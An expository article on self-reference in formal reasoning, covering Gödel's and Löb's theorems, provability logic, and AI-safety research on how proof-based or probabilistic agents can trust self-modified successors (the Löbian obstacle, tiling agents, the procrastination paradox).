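# Self-reference and self-trust in reasoning agents: proof, probability and heuristics

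## Proof, heuristic inference and sentences about themselves

The study of self-reference and self-trust in reasoning agents draws on mathematical logic, the philosophy of knowledge and artificial intelligence. It concerns reasoners, human or artificial, that reason about their own reasoning. Such a reasoner may want to know whether its methods are reliable, or whether to rely on a conclusion that it will reach later and cannot yet check. The central results date from the 1930s to the 1950s, when the logicians Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Hugo Löb worked out what a mathematical theory can prove about itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence later took up these theorems, because a machine that acts only on proofs is limited by what its theory can prove.

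A proof-based agent takes an action only after proving, in a fixed formal theory, that the action meets its goal. A heuristic reasoner draws conclusions from patterns, estimates and track records. It may use logic as a tool, and it can withdraw any conclusion. Because of Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent cannot in general approve a successor that acts on proofs in the same theory. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and they disagree about whether heuristic reasoners avoid it.

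### Two ways to expect a program to halt

Suppose a computer program starts from the number 1,000, subtracts 1 on each pass through a loop, and halts when it reaches 0. A deductive reasoner can prove that it halts, because a positive whole number can't keep falling by 1 forever without reaching 0. A cruder proof is to write out the whole run. Sebastian Oberhoff pointed out that every program that halts has a proof of this kind, in the discussion under *Incompleteness ex machina* (Aaronson, 2018), a blog post introducing his essay on Gödel's theorems. A program that runs forever has no finished run to write out, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

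A heuristic reasoner might predict whether the program stops without reading its code. Suppose it knows that the program comes from a folder of 500 similar ones, and that 495 of those stopped within a minute. Its credence (the probability a reasoner assigns to a sentence) that this one will stop too is about 99%. If it then learns that the programmer gave the folder's few endless loops file names like this one's, the credence drops. Adding premises can't undermine a deduction in this way, because a conclusion that follows from some axioms still follows when the reasoner adds more. A person may discover that a supposed proof was faulty, or come to reject an axiom, but neither makes a valid proof invalid.

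Mathematicians use both proof and heuristic inference. Aaronson is about 98% confident in P≠NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. He first gave 99.99999% for the claim that e+π is irrational, which is also unproved. Seeing a proof would hardly raise that figure, since the proof might contain an undiscovered error. He reasoned that at most one of e+π, e+2π, e+3π and so on can be rational (if two were, so would π be), and nothing suggests that it is e+π. When another commenter questioned the figure, he cut it to 99.99%, because he would probably get at least one of 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong. He was appealing to calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Gödel did not object to inductive methods in mathematics. According to *Notes to Kurt Gödel* (Kennedy, 2025), he remarked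 in his Gibbs lecture that such methods become more acceptable if one is a realist about mathematical objects.

### How arithmetic comes to contain sentences about proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The same procedure can then decide whether any finite list of formulas is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano Arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and the principle of mathematical induction.

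Peano Arithmetic is about numbers and has no vocabulary for formulas or proofs, so Gödel gave every formula a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns 1 to the symbol "0" and 5 to the symbol "=", so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. The formula's number is the product of the first three primes raised to those powers, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because every number has only one factorisation into primes, the symbols can be recovered mechanically from the number. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, the theory's name for the number one. A proof is a list of formulas, so it also has a code number.

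Checking a proof now amounts to a calculation on numbers, and arithmetic can express calculations, so there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first is the code of a proof of the formula coded by the second. Prefixing it with "there is a number x such that" gives the provability predicate, which is true of exactly the codes of provable sentences. Logicians write □P for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "P is provable in this theory". The proof relation is decidable, but provability is not, for a reason similar to that in the case of the halting program. A search through all proofs will find a proof of P if one exists, and the theory can then prove □P, but if none exists the search goes on forever.

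### The diagonal lemma

The next ingredient is a way to build a sentence about itself. The diagonal lemma covers every property of sentences that the theory can express by a formula A(x) about their code numbers. For any such A there is a sentence D for which the theory proves "D if and only if A holds of the code of D". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds D from nothing more than the substitution of a number into a formula:

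1. Consider formulas with one blank, the variable x. Given the code of such a formula and a number n, one can compute the code of the sentence that results from writing n in the blank. Arithmetic can express this computation.
2. With its help, write a new formula B(x): "take the formula whose code is x, write x in its blank, and the resulting sentence has property A".
3. B(x) is itself a formula with one blank, so it has a code. Call it k.
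4. Write k in the blank of B(x). The result, B(k), is the sentence D.

D is true exactly if the sentence produced by writing k in the blank of the formula with code k has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), and writing k in its blank produces D. The theory can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to the statement that D has property A. The construction is not circular, because k was fixed before D was formed. In the usual coding schemes, D does not contain its own code number, only instructions for computing it.

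A sentence of this sort, constructed to refer to its own provability, truth or probability, is called a diagonal sentence. People often paraphrase such sentences in the first person, as in "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this paraphrase, because the diagonal lemma gives only a provable equivalence between the sentence and the statement about it. The two have the same truth value but may differ in meaning. The theorems below need only the equivalence. Gödel proved only the special case for provability, and the general lemma apparently goes back to Rudolf Carnap in 1934.

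### What a theory cannot express or prove about itself

Tarski's theorem shows that truth for a theory's language, unlike provability in the theory, cannot be expressed within the theory. Suppose a consistent theory with enough arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A of its language, the theory proved "True of the code of A if and only if A". Applying the diagonal lemma to the property of not being true gives a sentence L, a formal relative of the liar's "this sentence is false", for which the theory proves "L if and only if L is not true". By assumption, the theory also proves "L is true if and only if L". The theory would then be inconsistent, so no such formula exists.

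Gödel's theorems follow from the same construction with "not provable" in place of "not true". The lemma now yields a sentence G for which the theory proves "G if and only if not □G", and this does not produce a paradox. If the theory proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked within the theory. By the equivalence it would then prove the negation of G as well, and so be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G. Under a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, it does not refute G either, which gives the first incompleteness theorem. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

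The second theorem says that a consistent theory like Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theory is consistent exactly if it does not prove a fixed contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1, and its own language expresses this as "not □⊥". By the argument in the last paragraph, if the theory is consistent, then G is unprovable and hence, by the equivalence, G holds. The theory can carry out that argument itself, so it proves "if not □⊥, then G". If it also proved "not □⊥", it would prove G, which a consistent theory cannot do.

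The second theorem does not prevent one theory from proving the consistency of another. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano Arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano Arithmetic does not contain. Gödel's theorems also do not apply to some weak theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which is complete and decidable. The result also depends on how one expresses provability. Rosser's trick used an artificial predicate that counts a proof of P only if no proof with a smaller code refutes P. For a consistent theory, this predicate picks out the same sentences as ordinary provability, yet the theory can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The second theorem therefore requires a provability predicate that meets certain conditions, and Löb gave the standard list of them.

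### The soundness schema, or "I trust my own reasoning"

Consistency is a modest thing to ask. Someone who relies on a theory wants it to be sound, that is, to prove only truths. The obvious way to put this is the single sentence "everything this theory proves is true", and Tarski's theorem rules that sentence out, since the theory has no formula for truth. What remains is an infinite list of sentences, one for each P:

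□P → P, or "if P is provable in this theory, then P".

This list is the soundness schema. Logicians also call its members reflection principles.

The schema is the formal version of "I trust my own reasoning". A reasoner that has just proved P does not need it, because it already has P. Trust matters when the reasoner has not seen the proof, for instance when it considers a theorem that it will prove next week or that another reasoner with the same axioms has announced. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. Someone who does not know whether the hypothesis is true may still be tempted to claim that if it is provable, it is true. Critch calls a claim of this form a "self-trust" statement. In the wider sense, self-trust means treating one's own present or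 future verdict that P as evidence for P, and the schema is its strictest form, in which the verdict is conclusive.

When P is ⊥, the schema gives "if □⊥, then ⊥". Since ⊥ is refutable, this is equivalent to "not □⊥", the statement that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove this statement, so it cannot prove every instance of its own schema. The theorem does not determine which other instances the theory can prove.

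### Löb's theorem

The answer came from a puzzle that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. Löb solved the problem in a 1955 paper. He credited the more general result, now called Löb's theorem, to the paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

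**Löb's theorem.** If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P.

The theory must contain enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, and its provability predicate must meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists for Peano Arithmetic:

1. If the theory proves A, it also proves □A.
2. The theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). In words: if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
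3. The theory proves □A → □□A. In words: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The first condition is that whenever there is a proof, the theory can confirm that the proof exists. The third is that the theory proves this about itself.

For the proof, assume that the theory proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P, or loosely "if I am provable, then P". The theory can then prove each of the following lines:

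1. S ↔ (□S → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □S → □(□S → P). Line 1 is a theorem, so by condition 1 it is provably provable, and condition 2 carries provability from its left side to its right.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2, by condition 2 again.
4. □S → □□S, by condition 3.
5. □S → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → P, from line 5 and the assumption □P → P.
7. S, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
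8. □S, from line 7, by condition 1.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only in line 6, and no step depends on the content of P. The first five lines show that if S is provable, then P is provable, and they hold for any P, even a false one. The assumption then lets the theory infer P from the provability of P, which the argument needs in order to prove S and then P.

Löb's theorem solves Henkin's puzzle. If H is provably equivalent to □H, the theory proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Gödel's second theorem also follows if we take P to be ⊥. A theory that proves its own consistency, "not □⊥", also proves □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

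Löb's theorem severely limits self-trust, because a theory can prove an instance of the soundness schema exactly when it can already prove the P in question, and then the schema isn't needed. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* observes that the instances Peano Arithmetic fails to prove are ones that would massively increase our confidence in it. Adding the whole schema as new axioms produces a stronger theory with its own provability predicate, to which Löb's theorem also applies. In Critch's example, if the Riemann Hypothesis is false and a theory proves "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, it is true", then the theory also proves the hypothesis and is unsound.

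Critch shows that the problem largely remains for a real machine, which can search only finitely many proofs. He measures the length of a proof in characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. If the theory proves that, for all k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the theory proves p(k) for every k beyond some point.

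Critch applies this to two programs that can read each other's code before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the length limit is large enough, both programs cooperate. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got this wrong at first, and it can seem that each program would wait for the other until its search ran out. They cooperate because their design ensures that a short enough proof of their cooperation would make them cooperate, which is the premise of the bounded theorem. The reasoning that blocks self-trust in general can thus bring about cooperation when the programs' design guarantees that premise.

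### What the theorem needs from a reasoner

Once the diagonal sentence is in place, the nine lines don't mention numbers, so the box could stand for any property of sentences that meets the three conditions, including belief. The logician Raymond Smullyan noticed a complete parallel between mathematical systems that prove propositions and logicians who believe them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses this parallel to criticize the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge has the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P", and the agent knows its axioms. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", Löb's theorem applies, and the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. In the most common logic of belief, an agent that believes itself consistent ends up believing a contradiction.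 Ahrenbach concludes that such logics must give up an axiom to describe human-like reasoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead suggests that it seems misguided to compare knowledge with formal provability or to combine them in one system, because knowledge implies truth by definition and formal provability has no such axiom.

Both lessons concern idealised agents, who believe everything that follows from what they believe. Löb's theorem depends on this property of deduction, whose conclusions are final and closed under inference. Conditions 1 and 3 rely on finality, since a theorem, once proved, stays proved and can be used as a fixed fact in further proofs. Condition 2 is closure under inference.

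Heuristic inference has neither feature. Aaronson changed his figure for e+π in response to one question from a stranger. Closure fails because a reasoner may hold "A" and "if A, then B" with a credence of 0.9 each, while the laws of probability guarantee only 0.8 for B. With ten premises at 0.9 each, the guaranteed minimum for what they jointly imply is zero. A heuristic reasoner that accepts whatever it finds 90% likely can therefore accept every premise of an argument and reasonably reject the conclusion. Aaronson makes the related point that human mathematicians work with formal systems without being absolutely certain that those systems are consistent.

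So the proof of Löb's theorem does not, as it stands, apply to such a reasoner. But the diagonal lemma requires none of the three conditions, only a property that the language can express. "The reasoner's credence in this sentence is below one half" qualifies if the credences come from a computation that arithmetic can describe. Tarski's argument does not use provability either. This raises the question of whether the difficulty is specific to proof, and disappears for a reasoner that treats no conclusion as final, or arises for any reasoner that models itself, whatever its method.

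## Why a theorem prover cannot approve its own successor

Löb's theorem becomes a practical limit when a machine has to decide whether to build another machine or rewrite its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, explains that a tiling agent is so named because it approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats. A successor here is any later agent whose existence depends on the present agent's choice, including a modified version of itself.

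### The missing step in the parent's proof

A parent agent wants to achieve a goal G. It takes an action only after proving, in a theory T, that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory. As before, □P stands for "P is provable in T". Let Act(b) stand for "the successor exists and takes action b". The parent can read the successor's design, and it knows that the successor will do something, perhaps because a slow but certain method of reaching G is always available. It tries to argue in T as follows:

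1. If the parent builds the successor, the successor will take some action b.
2. For every action b, Act(b) → □(Act(b) → G). This is the successor's rule, which the parent reads off the design.
3. So if the parent builds the successor, there is an action b for which both Act(b) and □(Act(b) → G) hold.
4. For every action b, □(Act(b) → G) → (Act(b) → G).
5. So if the parent builds the successor, G. This follows from lines 3 and 4.

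Line 5 is the proof that the parent's rule requires. But line 4 is the soundness schema for sentences of the form Act(b) → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 for an action b only if it already proves Act(b) → G. The parent would therefore need such a proof for every action open to the successor, which would mean doing the successor's planning in advance.

Having to predict a successor's exact actions would defeat the purpose of building a more capable one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that a parent should not have to do this, and they call this the Vingean principle. The parent should be able to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once, from the rule that governs them.

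*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the same difficulty without a successor that acts. Suppose a machine may take some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from that. It has to check every line of the proof, even though it has already concluded that the proof is valid. The machine can also get stuck without an assistant, if it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

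Both difficulties disappear if the machine may act on a proof of □A whenever it may act on a proof of A. But Weaver gives two cases that this change does not cover. In the first, the machine can prove "A or □A" but cannot prove either half, although a proof of either half would permit the action. In the second, the action requires a proof that A(n) holds for every number n, and the machine can prove only that each instance A(n) is provable.

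No consistent theory that contains Peano Arithmetic can always allow the inference from "every instance is provable" to "every instance is true". Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory". The theory proves that every A(n) is provable, because if n is not such a code, a calculation confirms it, and if n is such a code, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). Inferring that every A(n) is true would then prove the theory's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

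The machine also cannot ignore the word "provable" when it reads its results. Peano Arithmetic proves "if Peano Arithmetic's consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable". Without the two mentions of provability, this becomes "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Descending trust

The easy solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, in a form that also covers statements about an arbitrary number n. T₂ adds the schema for T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because line 4 is now one of the parent's axioms.

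Each approval uses up one level. A parent that starts with T₃ can build an agent with T₂, which can build one with T₁, which can build one with T₀. The agent with T₀ cannot approve a successor because there is no lower level. An agent whose theory combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on must still choose one Tₙ for its successor, and from there at most n approvals remain. Adding levels beyond the finite ones only postpones the end, because logicians number these levels with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

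The later agents can also prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule, and the player eventually wins regardless of the order of the cuts. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for any particular height, such as 5 or 500, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove the general statement because it can prove that each case is provable in Peano Arithmetic and then apply the schema. An agent with T₁ can therefore prove a general fact about the game that its successor with T₀ cannot.

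T₁₀₀ might be enough for a machine that expects to rewrite itself a hundred times. A reviewer in the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) counted such finite towers among the easier ways around the problem. The reviewer also suggested a modular agent whose axioms let it improve particular components as long as they keep some fairly weak properties, but found it reasonable that MIRI was not fully satisfied with these options. With a finite tower, the designer must fix the number of generations at the start, and small changes to the code use up levels as fast as large ones.

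### Repairs that keep the theory's strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of agents whose theories never fall below a fixed strength. One natural attempt, a sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on in which each contains the soundness schema for the next, is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so U₀ can prove that any proof in U₀ becomes a proof in U₁ when every index is raised by 1. U₀ can therefore go from "U₀ proves P" to "U₁ proves P", and from there to P by the soundness schema for U₁. This gives U₀ the soundness schema for itself, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

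Adding a condition to the schema fixes this. Let Uₙ have the axiom "if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then what Uₙ₊₁ proves is true", where ZF is a standard axiom system for set theory. Each agent can approve the next because it can check the condition for its own n by calculation. No agent can prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so the argument that raises all the indices fails.

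This works, but it also lets U₀ prove that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. U₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, U₀ would prove its own soundness and fall into contradiction. U₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent.

Benja Fallenstein's idea of parametric polymorphism avoids that belief. It adds a symbol k to the theory, standing for an unspecified whole number. Under the new axiom, for every formula φ(k), if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(k), then φ(k−1) is true. Every value of k is compatible with the axioms. When k = 0, the new axiom holds trivially. If the axioms hold when k = 5, then everything the theory proves about k is true of 5, which is what the new axiom requires when k = 6. The same step works from any value to the next.

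For example, the goal might be to keep a certain file intact for the next k steps. The successor starts one step after the parent and acts only on a proof that the file will survive k more steps. If k is greater than 0, the parent can conclude from the new axiom that the file will survive k−1 steps after the successor starts, which makes k steps when the parent's own step is included. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and that successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

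Löb's theorem does not apply, because the theory cannot prove that k is greater than 0 and so never obtains the unconditional schema. The drawback is that the theory does not settle which number k stands for, so the agent acts on guarantees that last for a number of steps it cannot specify. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as technical demonstrations rather than designs for a real machine. Weaver calls the constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, and suspects that any solution will be nonstandard unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

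The environment can also make it possible for an agent to approve an equal. Fallenstein and Soares had proved that certain proof-based agents can tile in an environment about which they can prove some basic properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that causal graphs of a specific structure, which are diagrams of what influences what, are such an environment. The Löbian obstacle therefore rules out only the direct argument through line 4. A theorem prover can still approve an equal in other ways, but the known ones all need some special feature of the theory, the goal or the environment.

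### Reflection in the HOL theorem prover

In "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this work in software. HOL (higher-order logic) is a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Fallenstein and Kumar defined a copy of HOL inside HOL, so that users can reason about what the copy proves.

To trust the copy's proofs, the outer system needs stronger assumptions than the copy has. Fallenstein and Kumar measured this strength in inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from anything smaller by the usual operations of set theory. If the copy proves a formula using n such cardinals, the formula is true if n+1 of them exist. The extra cardinal provides a set large enough to be a complete universe for the copy. To last through n rounds of checking future versions of itself, a program therefore has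 to start with an assumption about n such cardinals, and each round lowers that number by one.

According to Open Philanthropy's external reviewer, this was apparently the first demonstration of arbitrarily deep towers of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic on a computer. Specialists already knew that some kind of layering was necessary, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals to provide it in another proof system. The reviewer credited the paper with the connection to self-updating software and the first working machinery. The prototype automatically generates the theorems that link the layers. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately.

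The same reviewer was careful about how far the paper went. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and the reviewer thought it might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. Nor did they seem to have written a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which a program would need in order to examine the proofs that come with its next version. An internal reviewer was more generous and judged that the paper implements the new part of a solution to a model problem, an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. (Both internal reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would face the obstacle at all.)

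### A theory that calls its own theorems assertible

Weaver changes what the agent has to establish by adding a predicate, "assertible", which applies to any sentence that has a perfect rational justification, whether or not the justification is a proof in some particular theory. One of his axioms is that if A, then A is assertible. He deliberately omits the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because accepting it would mean accepting every justification at once as sound, including those that rely on the converse itself. For sentences about assertibility, he also gives up the law of excluded middle, the rule that a sentence is either true or not true.

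Another axiom declares the system's main axioms assertible. The system can then go through any of its own proofs line by line and show that the last line is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and each inference leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one. It therefore proves the single sentence "everything this system proves is assertible", and also that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because without the missing converse the system cannot infer that it *is* consistent.

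Diagonal sentences do not lead this system to prove a contradiction, or to prove that a contradiction is assertible. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the first axiom and also not assertible, so the system refutes L. It cannot conclude that L is not assertible, only that if L is assertible, so is a contradiction. If the converse principle were added, the system would prove both L and its negation, and with excluded middle it would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

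Weaver then lets the agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. This covers the assistant's report, the proof that is too long to write out, the disjunction "A or □A", and the case in which each instance is provable. Weaver shows that if the base theory's axioms are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. Peano Arithmetic together with the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but Weaver's system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

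Delegation remains the hard case because the parent has to vouch for every judgement the successor may make. One option is to let the successor think but not act, like the assistant in the earlier example. If the successor has to act, Weaver uses an unspecified number, much as parametric polymorphism does. The successor acts when it has proved that "the goal will be achieved" is assertible κ₂ times ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."). The parent can conclude only that this statement is itself assertible, which adds a layer. The parent's own rule requires κ₁ layers, and κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, so the proof succeeds.

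An endless line of agents needs an endless sequence of such numbers, each smaller than the last. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, although any finite stretch of the sequence causes no problem. All the agents reason in the same system, and since the numbers have no definite values, Weaver regards their criteria as effectively equivalent. Still, no agent ever proves outright that its action will achieve the goal.

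### The procrastination paradox

Some of these repairs let each agent rely on the next one without end, which can cause a different failure. For example, suppose a line of agents, one for each day, has the goal that somebody presses a button at least once, with no deadline. Each agent may press the button or leave it to its successor, but it may do either only if it can prove that the button gets pressed at some time.

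On Monday the agent considers leaving the button alone. It knows that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or act on a proof that someone later will. If Monday's agent can trust that proof, it can conclude that the button will be pressed either way, so it is permitted to leave the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor. If pressing the button takes any effort, nobody presses it, even though every agent has proved that a later one will.

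Descending trust prevents this. Every agent that passes the task on has to choose a successor with a weaker theory, and the theories run out after finitely many steps, so some agent must press the button itself. The agents with theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on have no such limit and can put off the task forever. Their theories are consistent, but what they prove about the button is false.

The argument fails because each agent's reason relies on the next agent's reason, and the chain never reaches an agent that simply presses the button. This matters more for some goals than for others. If a machine fails to keep a file intact, it fails at a definite moment, which a guarantee for the next k steps would cover if k were large enough. A failure to press a button "at some time" doesn't happen on any particular day, so a guarantee of no failure in the next k steps doesn't exclude it.

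The paradox depends on an infinite future. If the universe ends, or if the goal is to press the button within 30 days, the last agent has nobody to rely on and the problem disappears. A deadline is therefore a good practical remedy for any goal that can have one. But the formal theory still leaves out something about how people reason, because people see at once that somebody has to press the button even when the future is endless, and the formal agent that trusts its successors does not.

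The problem also arises outside proof. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle, and may answer at random where any fixed answer would be false. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that such an oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed and still report that no agent presses it. This is possible because the oracle's answers must be consistent with one another but need not correspond to an actual press.

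### Logics of knowledge and belief

The obstacle also affects agents that are not literally theorem provers. Ahrenbach traces how the standard logics of knowledge and belief come to contain the premises of Löb's theorem. Most of them state or imply the axiom of positive introspection, which says that if an agent believes P, it believes that it believes P. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka adopted this axiom for knowledge. The most common logic of knowledge doesn't list it, but it follows from two axioms of that logic, that what the agent knows is true and that an agent who does not know P knows that it does not. In Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic, an agent that believes P knows that it believes P, and it believes whatever it knows, so it also believes that it believes P.

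If the logic also has a law that the agent does not believe a contradiction, the agent ends up believing one, by the same steps that lead from Löb's theorem to Gödel's second theorem. The whole argument requires the agent to be able to form the diagonal sentence. The standard logics are consistent as they stand, and their basic language has no such sentences. Ahrenbach replies that humans can think about self-referential sentences, and that logicians already add one when they define P as common knowledge if P is true and everybody knows that P is common knowledge. This example supports him less than he suggests, because it has no negation or "if" in front of the self-reference, and logicians add it to the standard logic of knowledge without contradiction. His point about human thought does not depend on the example.

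At least one of the axioms therefore has to be dropped or weakened. Ahrenbach considers dropping the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, but that would break with the whole philosophical tradition, and he does not defend it. He proposes two systems with relaxed axioms, Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic ("epistemic" refers to knowledge, "doxastic" to belief). A logic in which agents believe all theorems and draw all consequences has to give up positive introspection to be safe from Löb's theorem. If it also keeps the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, an agent will not always know when it doesn't know something.

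### Soundness as a belief outside the theory

A bolder response denies that there is an obstacle. On this view, a formal theory only manipulates symbols, and "what this theory proves is true" is a claim about how those symbols relate to the world. An agent that acts on its theory already assumes this claim, just as people rely on formal reasoning every day without first proving it sound. The agent should therefore hold the claim as a belief outside the theory, where Löb's theorem does not apply. If it accepts its own proofs on this basis, it can accept the same proofs from anyone else.

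Commenters on the proposal objected that it moves the problem up one level. Let L be the theory, and let L′ be L plus the outside belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but that belief gives it no grounds to trust agents that use L′, including itself. Adding "L is sound" to L is harmless if L is sound, but adding "L together with this very belief is sound" brings back the problem from Löb's theorem.

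The proposer answered that a subordinate needs no opinion about soundness, because it only has to produce valid proofs in L and the parent supplies the trust. This is right for a subordinate that searches for proofs, and it resembles Weaver's treatment of the assistant. But a successor that must approve further successors needs the outside belief for the same reason as its parent, so the parent has to trust L′ after all. The critics also asked what the agent would do differently with the outside belief. If the belief never affects its decisions, the agent remains stuck at line 4. If it does affect them, the rule for action has changed, and the proposal has to show that an agent can approve a successor with the new rule.

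Other researchers no longer demand an exact guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, treats full certification of a successor as ruled out by Löb's theorem and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value.

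## Probabilities that refer to themselves

Self-reference also arises for a reasoner that uses credences instead of proofs. If a program computes those credences, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Q that is provably equivalent to "the reasoner's credence in Q is below 1/2".

Suppose the reasoner knows this equivalence and always knows what its credences are. If its credence in Q is below 1/2, it is certain of that fact, which is equivalent to Q, so its credence in Q has to be 1. If its credence in Q is 1/2 or higher, it is certain that Q is false, so its credence in Q has to be 0. No credence in Q is therefore consistent with these assumptions.

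An ordinary program can assign Q a probability without crashing, but that probability will be wrong by at least 1/2. If the program prints 0.6, Q is false, and if it prints 0.1, Q is true. The program can't correct the error, because moving the probability across 1/2 changes whether Q is true. This is milder than what happens to a formal theory, where a single contradiction lets the theory prove everything. The error spreads to the reasoner's other beliefs only if the reasoner must also be consistent about Q and about itself.

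The contradiction arises only if the reasoner has one definite credence in Q, knows that credence exactly, and obeys the laws of probability. Critics have questioned each of these assumptions.

### Believing oneself an anti-expert

The same difficulty can arise without mathematical logic. Suppose a scanner measures your confidence that a box contains a coin, and a machine puts a coin in the box exactly when that confidence is below 1/2. You know how the machine works. You are then an anti-expert about the coin, someone whose opinion falls on the wrong side of the question.

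In their paper on anti-experts, "I Can't Believe I'm Stupid" (2005), the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga distinguish between learning that a faculty is unreliable and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. A driver with an unreliable sense of direction should trust it less, but if it is nearly always wrong, she can use it by turning left whenever right feels correct. Her considered opinion about the route is then good, and only her first impression is anti-reliable.

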